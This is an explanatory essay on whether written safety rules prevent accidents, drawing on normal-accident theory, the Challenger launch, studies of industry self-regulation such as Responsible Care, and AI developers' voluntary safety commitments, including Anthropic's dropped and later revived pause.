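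## The case that written rules are a weak safeguard

Licensing, industry bodies and compulsory company plans are all based on the assumption that a good rule will control a hazard if it is enforced. Some sociologists and safety engineers doubt this, no matter who writes the rule. They think the worst accidents come from combinations of events that no rule-writer foresaw, and that daily pressure changes how people work until the written procedure no longer describes what they do. If they are right, an inspector could find every document in order at a plant that is close to disaster.

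### Normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed the most pessimistic version of this view after the accident at Three Mile Island. His *Normal Accidents* (1984) argues that accidents are inevitable, and in that sense "normal", in systems with two properties. *Interactive complexity* means parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. *Tight coupling* means a change in one part rapidly affects the others, which leaves little time to intervene.

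A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so engineers can work out in advance how it might fail. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department may take weeks to affect another. Perrow thought that nuclear plants were both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island, a stuck valve, a misleading light and a confusing water reading combined into a situation that the operators did not recognise. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) cites it as an accident that happened because operators followed the instructions from their training.

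Extra safeguards can make a system more complex. The builders of the Fermi reactor in Michigan installed a piece of zirconium as an additional safety feature. In 1966 it broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. A new procedure can cause similar trouble if it conflicts with an old one in circumstances its author did not consider.

Perrow also saw a contradiction in how such systems need to be run. Because they are tightly coupled, nobody has time to deliberate, so they need central control and drilled responses. But they are also complex, and only the people on the spot can see what is happening, so those people need the freedom to decide for themselves. He thought no organisation could fully provide both, and concluded that society should give up nuclear power.

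His theory is hard to test because there is no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling, and after almost any accident an analyst can find some interaction that surprised people. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins disputed even the theory's main example, arguing that ordinary management failures explained the accident better. Engineers had asked for clearer instructions after a similar event at Davis-Besse, so somebody had foreseen the accident and could have written a rule to prevent it.

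### Drift towards the boundary

Perrow's accidents can happen to an organisation that does everything its rules require. Rasmussen, whose six-level model traced rules from government down to the control room, focused more on how ordinary work gradually departs from the rules. He pictured staff choosing among many ways to do a job within three boundaries: financial failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe work. Managers push for efficiency to avoid financial failure, and staff look for easier methods to avoid overwork. Both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary, which is usually the hardest of the three to see.

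In a plant with several layers of defence, someone who bypasses one of them usually sees no effect, because the others still work. The safety of the next shortcut then depends on whether people in other departments have bypassed their own layers.

Rasmussen's example was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open. He traced the accident, which killed 193 people, to separate decisions about the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, berth and timetable. The people who made these decisions were trying to do their own jobs efficiently and could not see how their choices combined. He thought that in such a situation, preventing one trigger would only leave the accident to be set off by another.

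He was also sceptical of some obvious remedies. If a company widens the safety margin, people may use up the extra room, as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. A safety campaign can keep work away from the boundary, but only while the campaign lasts.

A computer simulation in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduced the drift Rasmussen described, so his explanation is at least coherent. The simulation does not show how often real organisations drift. Rasmussen relied partly on court reports from disasters such as Zeebrugge and Bhopal, and such reports don't cover companies that cut costs and stayed safe.

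### The Challenger launch

NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* on 28 January 1986. It broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that two rubber O-rings should have sealed.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem to 1977, when a pressure test showed that the joint opened slightly instead of closing. A NASA engineer reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one of the main rings. The designers had expected no burning, but NASA and the rocket's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, responded by calculating how much burning a ring could survive. At one point they predicted burns of at most 0.090 inches and believed that the joint would still seal at 0.095, a margin of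 less than 6%. Later tests raised the 0.095 figure to 0.125.

In July 1985, after gas had burned through a shuttle booster's main O-ring and damaged its backup, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. The Presidential Commission found that Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager who had imposed the constraint, regularly waived it. That December, a Thiokol engineer wrote to his company's project director asking to have the problem closed in the tracking system, although the engineer's team was still looking for a solution. Four days later the director asked NASA to close it. When the commission asked the engineer why he had made the request, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." NASA staff marked the problem as closed five days before the Challenger launch. Mulloy called this a mistake, but because of it the constraint did not come up in the final review.

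The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F (12°C), because cold made the rings less flexible. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F (2°C), according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The Presidential Commission noted with some surprise that nobody had invited NASA's safety staff to the discussion.

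The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the case as an example of managers breaking rules. In the archives she found that NASA had a clear decision procedure and had followed it consistently. She called what had gone wrong the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people repeatedly accept a departure from what they expected until it becomes the new standard.

Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why each step seemed reasonable. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, so engineers believed they had fixed the problem. Later the damage became so common that it seemed to confirm their predictions. NASA's four-level review before each launch was open and adversarial, but senior reviewers relied on analysis from the same project teams that had already accepted the damage. Vaughan calls this *structural secrecy* because the organisation's structure obscured how serious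 the problem was, though no one tried to conceal it. Following every rule made people more confident because they believed they had done everything possible.

The shuttle had flown 24 times without disaster, but this was weaker evidence of safety than it must have seemed. If each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of ending in disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still be (24/25)²⁴, or about 38%. In 2003 NASA lost the shuttle *Columbia* and another seven people after years of accepting a different kind of damage, from insulating foam that broke off during launches.

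Vaughan's account is a better explanation than managerial recklessness for why so many competent people agreed to fly. But the launch constraint was also badly designed, because the person responsible for keeping the project moving could waive it himself. The constraint might have stopped the flights if only someone outside the project could lift it, so the case does not prove that rules could not have worked.

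### How often do people break procedures?

According to Rasmussen, people practically never follow rules to the letter, so civil servants can protest simply by "working to rule". Even nuclear plant operators repeatedly modify their instructions, usually for reasons he considered sensible given their workload and available time.

Direct observation supports him. *On Error Management* (2000), by the psychologist Robert Helmreich, describes research in which observers sat in airline cockpits on more than 300 normal flights. Deliberate departures from procedure made up 54% of the errors they recorded. Only 2% of those departures had consequences for the flight, compared with 69% of errors caused by a lack of skill. McDonald and colleagues (2000) surveyed aircraft maintenance technicians in Europe and found that 34% had not followed the official method for the task they had just completed.

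Because most violations do no immediate harm, a dangerous one can become a habit. In later cockpit observations, crews who broke a rule on purpose were also more likely to make accidental mistakes. Hale, Borys and Adams, in *Safety regulation*, cite evidence that managers are just as likely to break rules as operators.

Safety researchers disagree about what to do with such findings. In *Working to rule, or working safely?*, Hale and Borys (2013) reviewed research published since 1986 and found two models of workplace rules. In the top-down model, experts work out the safe method in advance and impose it as a limit on what staff may do. This model treats violations as bad behaviour that managers should suppress. In the bottom-up model, rules are patterns of skilled action that develop from experience, and competent workers can adapt them to situations the rule-writers did not foresee.

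The top-down model suits new staff, who need to be told what to do, and emergencies, where there is no time to work out a response. It also gives inspectors something to check. But managers may blame workers for breaking a rule that nobody could follow. The bottom-up model makes better use of experience, but a skilled worker can be wrong, and outsiders may never learn what workers actually do.

Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism*, found both models in use in a Dutch air force squadron of 55 people. They interviewed 12 squadron members and collected 33 situations in which goals such as safety, productivity and compliance conflicted. In one, a request to use land for training involved at least two weeks of paperwork, so staff condensed the necessary information into one page, which the rules allowed.

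The squadron broke a rule in only 3 of the 33 original situations (9%), and in two of those cases nobody outside the unit could see it. The researchers chose a unit known for its inventiveness and asked about difficulties, so this figure doesn't estimate how often people break rules in general. The more useful finding is that staff passed their solutions on informally, with no sign that anyone had tested them for new dangers or shared them with other units. Because the air force expected full compliance, staff had little reason to reveal better methods, and the air force had no chance to catch solutions that made things worse.

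### Organisations with good records

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying what they called *high reliability organisations*, which rarely failed despite doing dangerous work. Their main examples were American air traffic control and two aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a crowded, moving deck. If these organisations could operate safely year after year, Perrow was wrong to think that serious accidents were inevitable.

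The researchers found that leaders and staff agreed on the importance of safety, trained constantly, learned from small mistakes and duplicated important tasks. On a carrier, for example, at least three people control the setting of the gear that catches a landing aircraft. Normal decisions follow the chain of command, but even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. Carriers also have many written procedures, so their safety does not come from letting people improvise freely.

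Dulac and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that these cases refute Perrow. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers made it loosely coupled, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. The aircraft carriers were operating in peacetime, when a captain could delay flights in bad weather with little consequence, and their rate of landing accidents was still fairly high compared with many other risky activities.

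The space shuttle was a much harder case because NASA did not fully understand its technology and had to satisfy Congress with a regular launch schedule. The shuttle had just over 4,000 parts in its most critical categories, and at any one time more than 3,000 waivers allowed it to fly with unresolved problems. Telling NASA to put safety first would not have settled which of those problems had to be fixed before the next launch.

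### Designing better constraints

Nancy Leveson, the engineer whose control theory some researchers have applied to algorithms, co-wrote that critique. She also thinks Perrow gave up too early. He was right that backup devices add complexity, but engineers can instead replace a hazardous material with a safer one, remove unnecessary connections, or fit an interlock that cuts the power whenever someone opens a cabinet.

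Leveson's model, STAMP, treats an accident as a failure of control. It starts with *safety constraints*, conditions that must always hold. Each constraint needs a *controller*, which can be a person, a machine or an organisation. The controller needs a way to act, feedback about what is happening, and an accurate picture of the system, which she calls a *process model*. An analyst looks for places where any of these could be missing or wrong.

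The loss of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 shows why she starts with constraints rather than broken parts. Investigators concluded that the spacecraft's legs probably produced a signal when they unfolded during descent, and that the software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines too early, causing the crash. The legs and the software had both worked as specified. The constraint was that the engines must stay on until touchdown, and an engineer who started there would have had to ask what besides a landing could make the software turn them off.

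In 2000, contaminated drinking water in Walkerton, Ontario, made about 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The provincial government had closed its water-testing laboratory, and the private laboratories that replaced it did not have to report contamination to the ministry responsible, so the ministry kept its rules and legal powers but lost the information it needed to use them.

At Buncefield, the constraint would have been that no petrol may enter a tank already at its safe maximum. The supervisors were supposed to enforce it, but their gauge stuck, and people elsewhere controlled the flow in two of the three pipelines. An analyst who checked what feedback and control the supervisors had would have found both problems before any padlock was missing.

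Leveson's model is only a partial answer to Perrow. Someone still has to think of the right constraints, which is much easier for accidents that have already happened, like those discussed in her paper. But the model gives rule-writers a more practical option than abandoning the technology or adding another procedure.

### Hopkins's defence of compliance

Hopkins accepts that companies need to think about risk and not just obey instructions, but he objects to leaving that thinking to people who must decide quickly and under pressure. In *Risk-management and rule-compliance* (2011), which uses Buncefield as one of its examples, he argues that risk assessment gives such people very little guidance, so the company should do the analysis beforehand and turn the result into a rule wherever it can.

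A supervisor filling a tank cannot recalculate the chance of an explosion every few minutes, but can follow an instruction to stop at a set level. The Buncefield supervisors had no clear instruction of that kind, and more discretion would not have helped them.

The *Challenger* decision also supports Hopkins. On the eve of the launch, Thiokol's engineers had to use incomplete data to argue for a 53°F limit against managers who wanted to fly. If NASA had already made that limit a launch rule, the managers would have had to justify breaking it. A rule made in calm conditions puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to take the risk. The temperature rule would still have needed protection from the routine waivers that made the earlier constraint useless.

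His argument is strongest where the danger is well understood and the rule is clear. It is weaker for a new technology, where the people writing the rule may know little more than the people who have to follow it.

### Does safety culture matter?

People who doubt the power of rules often recommend improving an organisation's *safety culture*, its general attitudes and approach to safety and risk. The term became popular after advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency used it to explain the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Culture is hard to measure directly, so researchers usually measure *safety climate*, which is how much priority staff believe their organisation gives to safety. They might ask staff in a questionnaire whether supervisors ignore safety rules when work is behind schedule.

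Christian, Bradley and colleagues combined the results of about 90 studies in *Workplace safety* (2009). When researchers averaged the answers of a whole work group, the correlation between safety climate and accidents and injuries was −0.39, on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. The correlation was only −0.14 for individuals' own views of the climate. Squaring the correlations gives the share of the variation in accidents associated with climate, about 15% for groups and 2% for individuals. The group result is respectable for research of this kind, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

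It is also uncertain whether a poor safety climate causes injuries or results from them. *Safety climate and injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) found that injuries predicted safety climate better than climate predicted injuries. People who have just seen a colleague hurt may well rate their employer's safety climate lower. The link can also look stronger than it is when the same people report both their accidents and their opinions.

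Poor reporting can have the opposite effect. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) compared the official injury logs of 38 construction companies with medical records. Companies with a poor safety climate had left out 81% of the injuries they should have recorded, compared with 47% at companies with a good one. Official figures therefore understate injuries most at the companies with the worst safety climate. All these studies mainly count everyday injuries, because explosions and meltdowns are too rare to compare this way, and a company can be good at preventing falls while neglecting its pressure valves.

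Safety climate surveys are worth doing because they can warn of problems, especially when a group's score suddenly falls, but they are a poor basis for deciding that a company can do without firm rules.

### Feedback, slack and the power to object

If work drifts away from written procedures, somebody has to find out how people do it in practice. Suppose a shortcut causes an accident once in every 100,000 uses. A worker who takes it once a day, 220 days a year for 40 years, uses it 8,800 times and has about a 92% chance of retiring without an accident. From personal experience, the shortcut will seem safe. But a company where 1,000 people take it that often can expect about two accidents a year, so it can detect a risk that no single worker could, provided that people admit to using the shortcut.

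Hale and colleagues recommend a continuous cycle in which managers monitor how staff use a rule, find out why anyone departs from it, and then either enforce it or redesign it with the people who have to follow it. The researchers warn that detailed rules from a regulator can break this cycle, because a company cannot change or scrap rules that do not fit. Their paper was commissioned by the Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours less regulation, but the problem they describe is real. Hale and colleagues also report that small businesses often prefer clear, detailed rules because they lack the staff to write their own.

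If Rasmussen was right about drift, outside rules have an important advantage, because a company under financial pressure can relax its own standards just when it most needs them. Dulac and colleagues suggest that enforcing standards from outside could keep budgets and schedules from eroding safety work. A sensible division would let the company revise its working methods while someone else controls the limits it must not cross.

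Organisations also need slack, meaning enough spare time, money or distance to deal with a problem before it causes an accident. The space between aircraft gives air traffic controllers this slack. NASA's launch schedule left too little time to thoroughly study problems that the shuttle seemed able to withstand. A rule that requires staff to stop work and investigate is of little use if the schedule allows no time for it.

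Finally, people need the power to act on an objection. On aircraft carriers, a junior sailor can stop a landing but cannot order one, and so can depart from the plan only in the safer direction. This would be harder to arrange in a plant where stopping suddenly is itself dangerous. Thiokol's engineers could object only to managers who were free to overrule them. After *Challenger*, the commission told NASA to create a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office without that authority, and when *Columbia* broke up 17 years later, safety staff were still funded by the programmes they were supposed to check.

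## Do company rules hold when they become costly?

Almost any company can keep a safety rule that costs little. People who would rely on company policies and people who would rely on law disagree first about whether a company will still keep the rule when doing so means losing customers or falling behind a rival.

Suppose two companies sell similar products, and each can either keep an expensive safety rule or relax it. The table shows invented figures for their yearly profits in millions, with Company A's profit first in each pair.

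| | B keeps the rule | B relaxes the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the rule** | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| **A relaxes the rule** | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

If company B keeps its safety rule, company A earns 8 by keeping its own and 10 by relaxing it. If B relaxes its rule, A earns 2 by keeping its own and 4 by relaxing it. A therefore does better by relaxing whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both end up with 4, although they would have earned 8 each if both had kept their rules. Economists call this a *collective action problem*, and it can lead companies to relax their rules even when their managers want to be careful.

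In either case, a company gains 2 by relaxing the rule, so a fine of more than 2 would make keeping it the better choice. If inspectors catch only half of all breaches, the fine has to exceed 4.

Companies can also escape the trap without a fine if they face the same choice every year. Each can threaten to relax its rule permanently if the other does. A company that breaks its rule then gains 2 this year but loses 4 in every later year, which is unprofitable if it values next year's profit at more than a third of this year's. The threat works only if each company can see what the other is doing. It also fails if a company thinks the next product will decide the whole contest, as some AI developers might.

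All this assumes that the rule costs the company more than it saves. Some safety measures pay for themselves, so whether a company keeps a rule depends partly on which kind it is.

### Responsible Care

After the Bhopal disaster, the American chemical industry's poor reputation was a problem for all its companies, because most people did not distinguish one from another. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade group, launched a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

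The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as pollution, process safety and emergency planning. The codes specified what companies should manage but not what results they had to achieve. One required companies to keep reducing waste but gave no amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. The association expelled nobody for falling short, and one of its board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress each year and sent in a form signed by the chief executive, which no outsider had to check.

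King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme reduced pollution. This was possible because federal law already required plants to report their toxic emissions. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. They scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

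Responsible Care's members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry still fell by nearly half over the period.

Companies chose whether to join, so this comparison may reflect differences that existed beforehand. A company with old, dirty plants might have joined to get help or protect its reputation, then improved slowly because its plants were old. King and Lenox tried to correct for such differences by looking at whether companies changed after joining or leaving. The gap between members and non-members was then no longer statistically significant. But few companies joined or left, so this test could easily have missed a real effect. Together, the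 results don't support the claim that the programme cut pollution, and only weakly support the claim that it made things worse.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with self-selection better by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, if local pressure over a plant in New Jersey led Dow Chemical to join, its plant in Louisiana would become a member too, although nothing had changed in Louisiana. They also used the fact that some companies had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

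Their final results, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress. An earlier draft with fewer plants found an increase of 7–9% in several tests and no average effect in others. The direction of the result is therefore more believable than its size. The method also assumes that companies do not carry cleaner technology from one plant to another. If Dow did, pressure in New Jersey could have reduced pollution in Louisiana directly.

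The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) used similar methods and estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by more than two-thirds. The two findings are compatible, because an explosion wrecks the company's own equipment and gets into the news, while routine emissions mostly harm other people and attract little attention. The accident study is more relevant to hazardous industries than the pollution studies that critics of self-regulation usually cite, and it is much more favourable to voluntary rules. Both findings concern the original programme, before members had to obtain outside certification.

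### The effect of inspectors and of profit

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel examined when companies keep promises to police themselves. They studied American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had used a federal scheme that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations.

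Sites were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. This fits the payoff table, since a company that knows inspectors are watching its rival has less reason to fear that the rival will undercut it. Sites with poor compliance records were less likely to keep their commitments, which weakens the case for relying on self-regulation to reform the worst companies.

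They found that sites that made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment were also less likely to keep it, which fits the table less well. These sites may have mainly wanted the threat to go away. Regular inspection therefore seems to support voluntary rules better than an ultimatum does. However, regulators do not choose at random which sites to inspect or threaten, so some of the difference may come from the sites themselves.

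Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) is evidence for the other side. Starting in the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power companies. The utilities could generally recover their costs through regulated prices, but the new owners depended on market revenue. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

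Hausman compared the change in safety at the reactors that utilities sold with the change over the same years at those they kept, to account for any improvement common to the whole industry. She found that safety did not get worse after the sales, and on some measures it improved.

The likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. A 1,000-megawatt plant selling power at $40 a megawatt-hour earns 1,000 × 24 × $40 = $960,000 a day. An owner who depends on that income has a strong reason to maintain the equipment well, because the faults that endanger a reactor often shut it down too.

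Her result counts against the view that financial pressure always pushes work towards the safety boundary. But it does not show that company rules are enough without law, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspected both groups and both belonged to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. She could also only measure fairly common problems. A precaution against an accident expected once in 10,000 years saves its owner almost nothing in any period a researcher could study.

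### Anthropic's commitment to pause

A filter that stops an AI model from helping someone make a weapon is more like pollution control than reactor maintenance, because most of the benefit goes to the public. The developer pays for the filter, which also annoys customers by blocking some harmless questions. Keeping a promise to stop building a model until it is safe could cost the developer far more.

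In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that there was always an exception. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, also allowed Anthropic to lower its own protections if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. If it did so, Anthropic would press the US government to act.

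The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy dropped the implied commitment. Anthropic argued that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do, and that if it paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The payoff table doesn't fully capture this argument, which concerns public safety as well as profit. The argument is also convenient for a company that would lose money by pausing, and nobody can check it without knowing what the other developers would have done.

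Anthropic gave other reasons too. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, and passing them did not prove that a model was dangerous. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such a trial ended, stronger models were available. The federal government had also done less about AI safety than the company had hoped. And a single company might be unable to achieve one of the higher levels of protection, since the research organisation RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers would probably need help from the national security community.

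Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels loosely enough to meet easily, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

Anthropic did keep the less expensive part of its policy. In May 2025 it activated the filters and security measures it had promised for models that might help with chemical or biological weapons, although it was not certain its models had crossed the threshold. It described the cost as reasonable, said the policy had led it to develop better filters, and kept these protections in the new version of the policy.

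Anthropic changed its pause commitment before the commitment required it to stop anything. It said that the situation it feared, in which careful developers wait while others race ahead, had "not yet arisen". A study that counted only broken commitments would miss this change.

### Was dropping it a mistake?

Williams and Freund, who wrote for the research organisation GovAI, at first disliked the change but came to view it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options for a case where it could not make a model safe enough: pause and fall behind, use the exception in its policy and go ahead, or admit in advance that it might not pause. Relying on the exception would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small even when it was not. The third option seemed best to them.

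The old rule also had a fault familiar to regulators, according to Williams and Freund. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold triggered expensive duties, so Anthropic had a reason not to do so. Williams and Freund welcomed the new risk reports, which also cover some models used only inside the company. But they worried that the change would make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that competitors would use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They thought Anthropic could have made additional firm commitments at little cost, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

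Critics were more concerned with broken trust. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. He says many people worried about AI had seen such policies as a compromise that let a company go ahead for now because it would have to pause if it could not meet its own conditions. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. When an earlier critic complained that it was unclear when Anthropic would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear". Mowshowitz also notes that the old exception let Anthropic follow a careless rival across a threshold, whereas the new policy may allow it to cross first.

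The two sides agree on more than the argument suggests. Mowshowitz thought it better to announce the change than to break the rule quietly later, and Habryka called the old policy unworkable. Neither thought Anthropic should pause just because it had said it would. If they are right, the promise was never a strong safeguard, and the main harm came from letting people believe it was. That harm is serious because regulators and rival companies will find it harder to rely on the next promise.

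Mowshowitz also said he would publicly acknowledge that he had been wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at a significant cost to itself.

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced steps that may meet this test. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it has also delayed training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's steps as voluntary and unilateral.

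The announcement is good evidence that a developer will sometimes accept a disadvantage that its rivals can avoid. It is much weaker evidence that written rules hold, because Anthropic left itself free to decide when to stop and when to resume. The disadvantage may also have been smaller than it would have been a year earlier. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of other large AI companies backed a slowdown in September. Pausing for a few weeks while rivals are also hesitating would be a much easier test than pausing for six months while they release better models.

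Amodei thinks competition can improve safety, in what he calls a "race to the top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice after a few people tell them this. In the payoff table, this would raise the reward for keeping the rule. It probably works best for practices that are cheap to copy. Amodei also wants legislation to require testing, outside evaluators inside companies and limits on the speed of development.

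### What the frameworks say about rivals

Like Anthropic, other developers have made promises that depend on what their rivals do. One test in Meta's February 2025 framework was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a rival's release of a similar model could make Meta's own count as less dangerous. OpenAI and Google DeepMind made their promises more explicitly conditional on other developers' actions.

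| Framework | How a rival's conduct can change the rule | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | It might lower its protections if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | It will delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or until it matches rivals who all have strong protections | Clear or strong evidence about the rivals |
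| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections | Confirm the change in risk, announce the adjustment, avoid adding meaningfully to the risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Its use of its own protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones | None specified |
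| Meta, February 2025 | A rival's model may make its own less than "unique" | None specified |

OpenAI's clause is the most carefully limited of these, because the company would have to explain itself publicly before using it. But even a developer that follows it honestly can help to lower standards across the industry. Once one company offers an unfiltered model, a second adds little danger, since anyone with bad intentions can already use the first. Each remaining company can then truthfully say that removing its own filters makes little difference. Restoring the filters is harder than removing them, because the first company to do so loses customers and protects almost nobody.

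In 2024, Anthropic's default was to keep strict protections and lower them if other companies failed to match them. For its most capable models, it now promises a lower level of protection by default and will raise it if others do. In a repeated version of the payoff table, two companies that start by keeping their rules can continue for years, but if each waits for strong evidence of the other's caution, they may never start.

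Two features of the new policy reduce this danger. Anthropic keeps its existing weapons protections whatever its rivals do, and since April it has said explicitly that it may pause even where the policy does not require it. The July version says Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Regulators would not normally accept "strongly consider" as a licence condition, but the phrase makes it harder for managers to tell staff that a pause is out of the question.

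### Have AI companies kept their promises?

Independent checks are scarce, and most rely on what companies choose to publish. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), scored 16 companies on eight promises they made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on that measure.

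The low score is consistent with the payoff table, because good security is expensive. But companies also have good reason to keep quiet about their security, and doing so would lower their scores too. The researchers could score only public evidence, so they could not distinguish between these explanations.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish a safety framework, and four more joined later. By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 had published one. Writing one costs a large company very little, so competition hardly explains why the other eight did not.

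Whether a company has followed its framework is harder to judge. A company that both writes and interprets a rule can narrow it without changing the wording. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore California's SB 53, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as High. The group understood the framework to require extra protections at that level in case the model itself misbehaved. OpenAI replied that these protections applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, but accepted that the wording was ambiguous.

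Companies can also postpone an expensive duty by testing badly, because a weak test makes a model look less capable and so delays stricter protections. In its review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic disclosed that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or make several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk to be low and began tracking such gaps. It deserves credit for reporting these lapses, but outsiders would not otherwise know about them.

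Anthropic's record is better on some of the goals that replaced its older commitments. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists a plan to build an internal system that would find ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. The company reported finishing the system in October 2026, almost three months early. But this research project also improved Anthropic's product, and it did not require the company to hold anything back.

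### What would settle the question

The companies in these studies kept their rules best when a breach would also have hurt them, or when an outsider was monitoring them and their competitors. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". Trade associations are badly placed to impose them, partly because antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish each other. So far, AI developers face few such outsiders, and the benefits of their most expensive precautions go mostly to other people.

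There are only about a dozen leading AI developers, probably too few for a statistical study like those of the chemical industry to settle whether company rules hold when they become costly. But researchers could learn a lot by comparing one company's legal and voluntary promises. Anthropic, for example, has a compliance framework that California can enforce and a voluntary policy that it can change more freely. If it relaxed the voluntary promises under competitive pressure but kept equally expensive legal ones, that would be strong evidence that enforcement matters. If it kept both, the case for leaving more to companies would be stronger than the pollution studies suggest.

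For this comparison, researchers would need to know when each rule first became expensive to follow, how much following it would have cost, and what the company decided. They would also need to see decisions to rewrite a rule or to conclude that a model fell just short of a threshold. Published frameworks contain little of this information. Evaluators working inside the companies could record it if they are free to publish what they find. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. An obvious first case for them is the company's current pause, where they could record whether it resumes releases because its protections have caught up or because a competitor has caught up.

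## Does legal regulation reduce accidents?

Companies seem to follow their own rules more closely when outsiders are watching, and one purpose of law is to provide those outsiders. Most of the good evidence on whether outside inspectors prevent accidents comes from ordinary workplaces, where injuries are common enough to study statistically and officials have sometimes chosen at random which workplaces to inspect.

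The lottery matters because inspectors usually visit a site after something has gone wrong. A factory that has just had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, so its injuries may fall after an inspection that had no effect.

### Inspections by lottery

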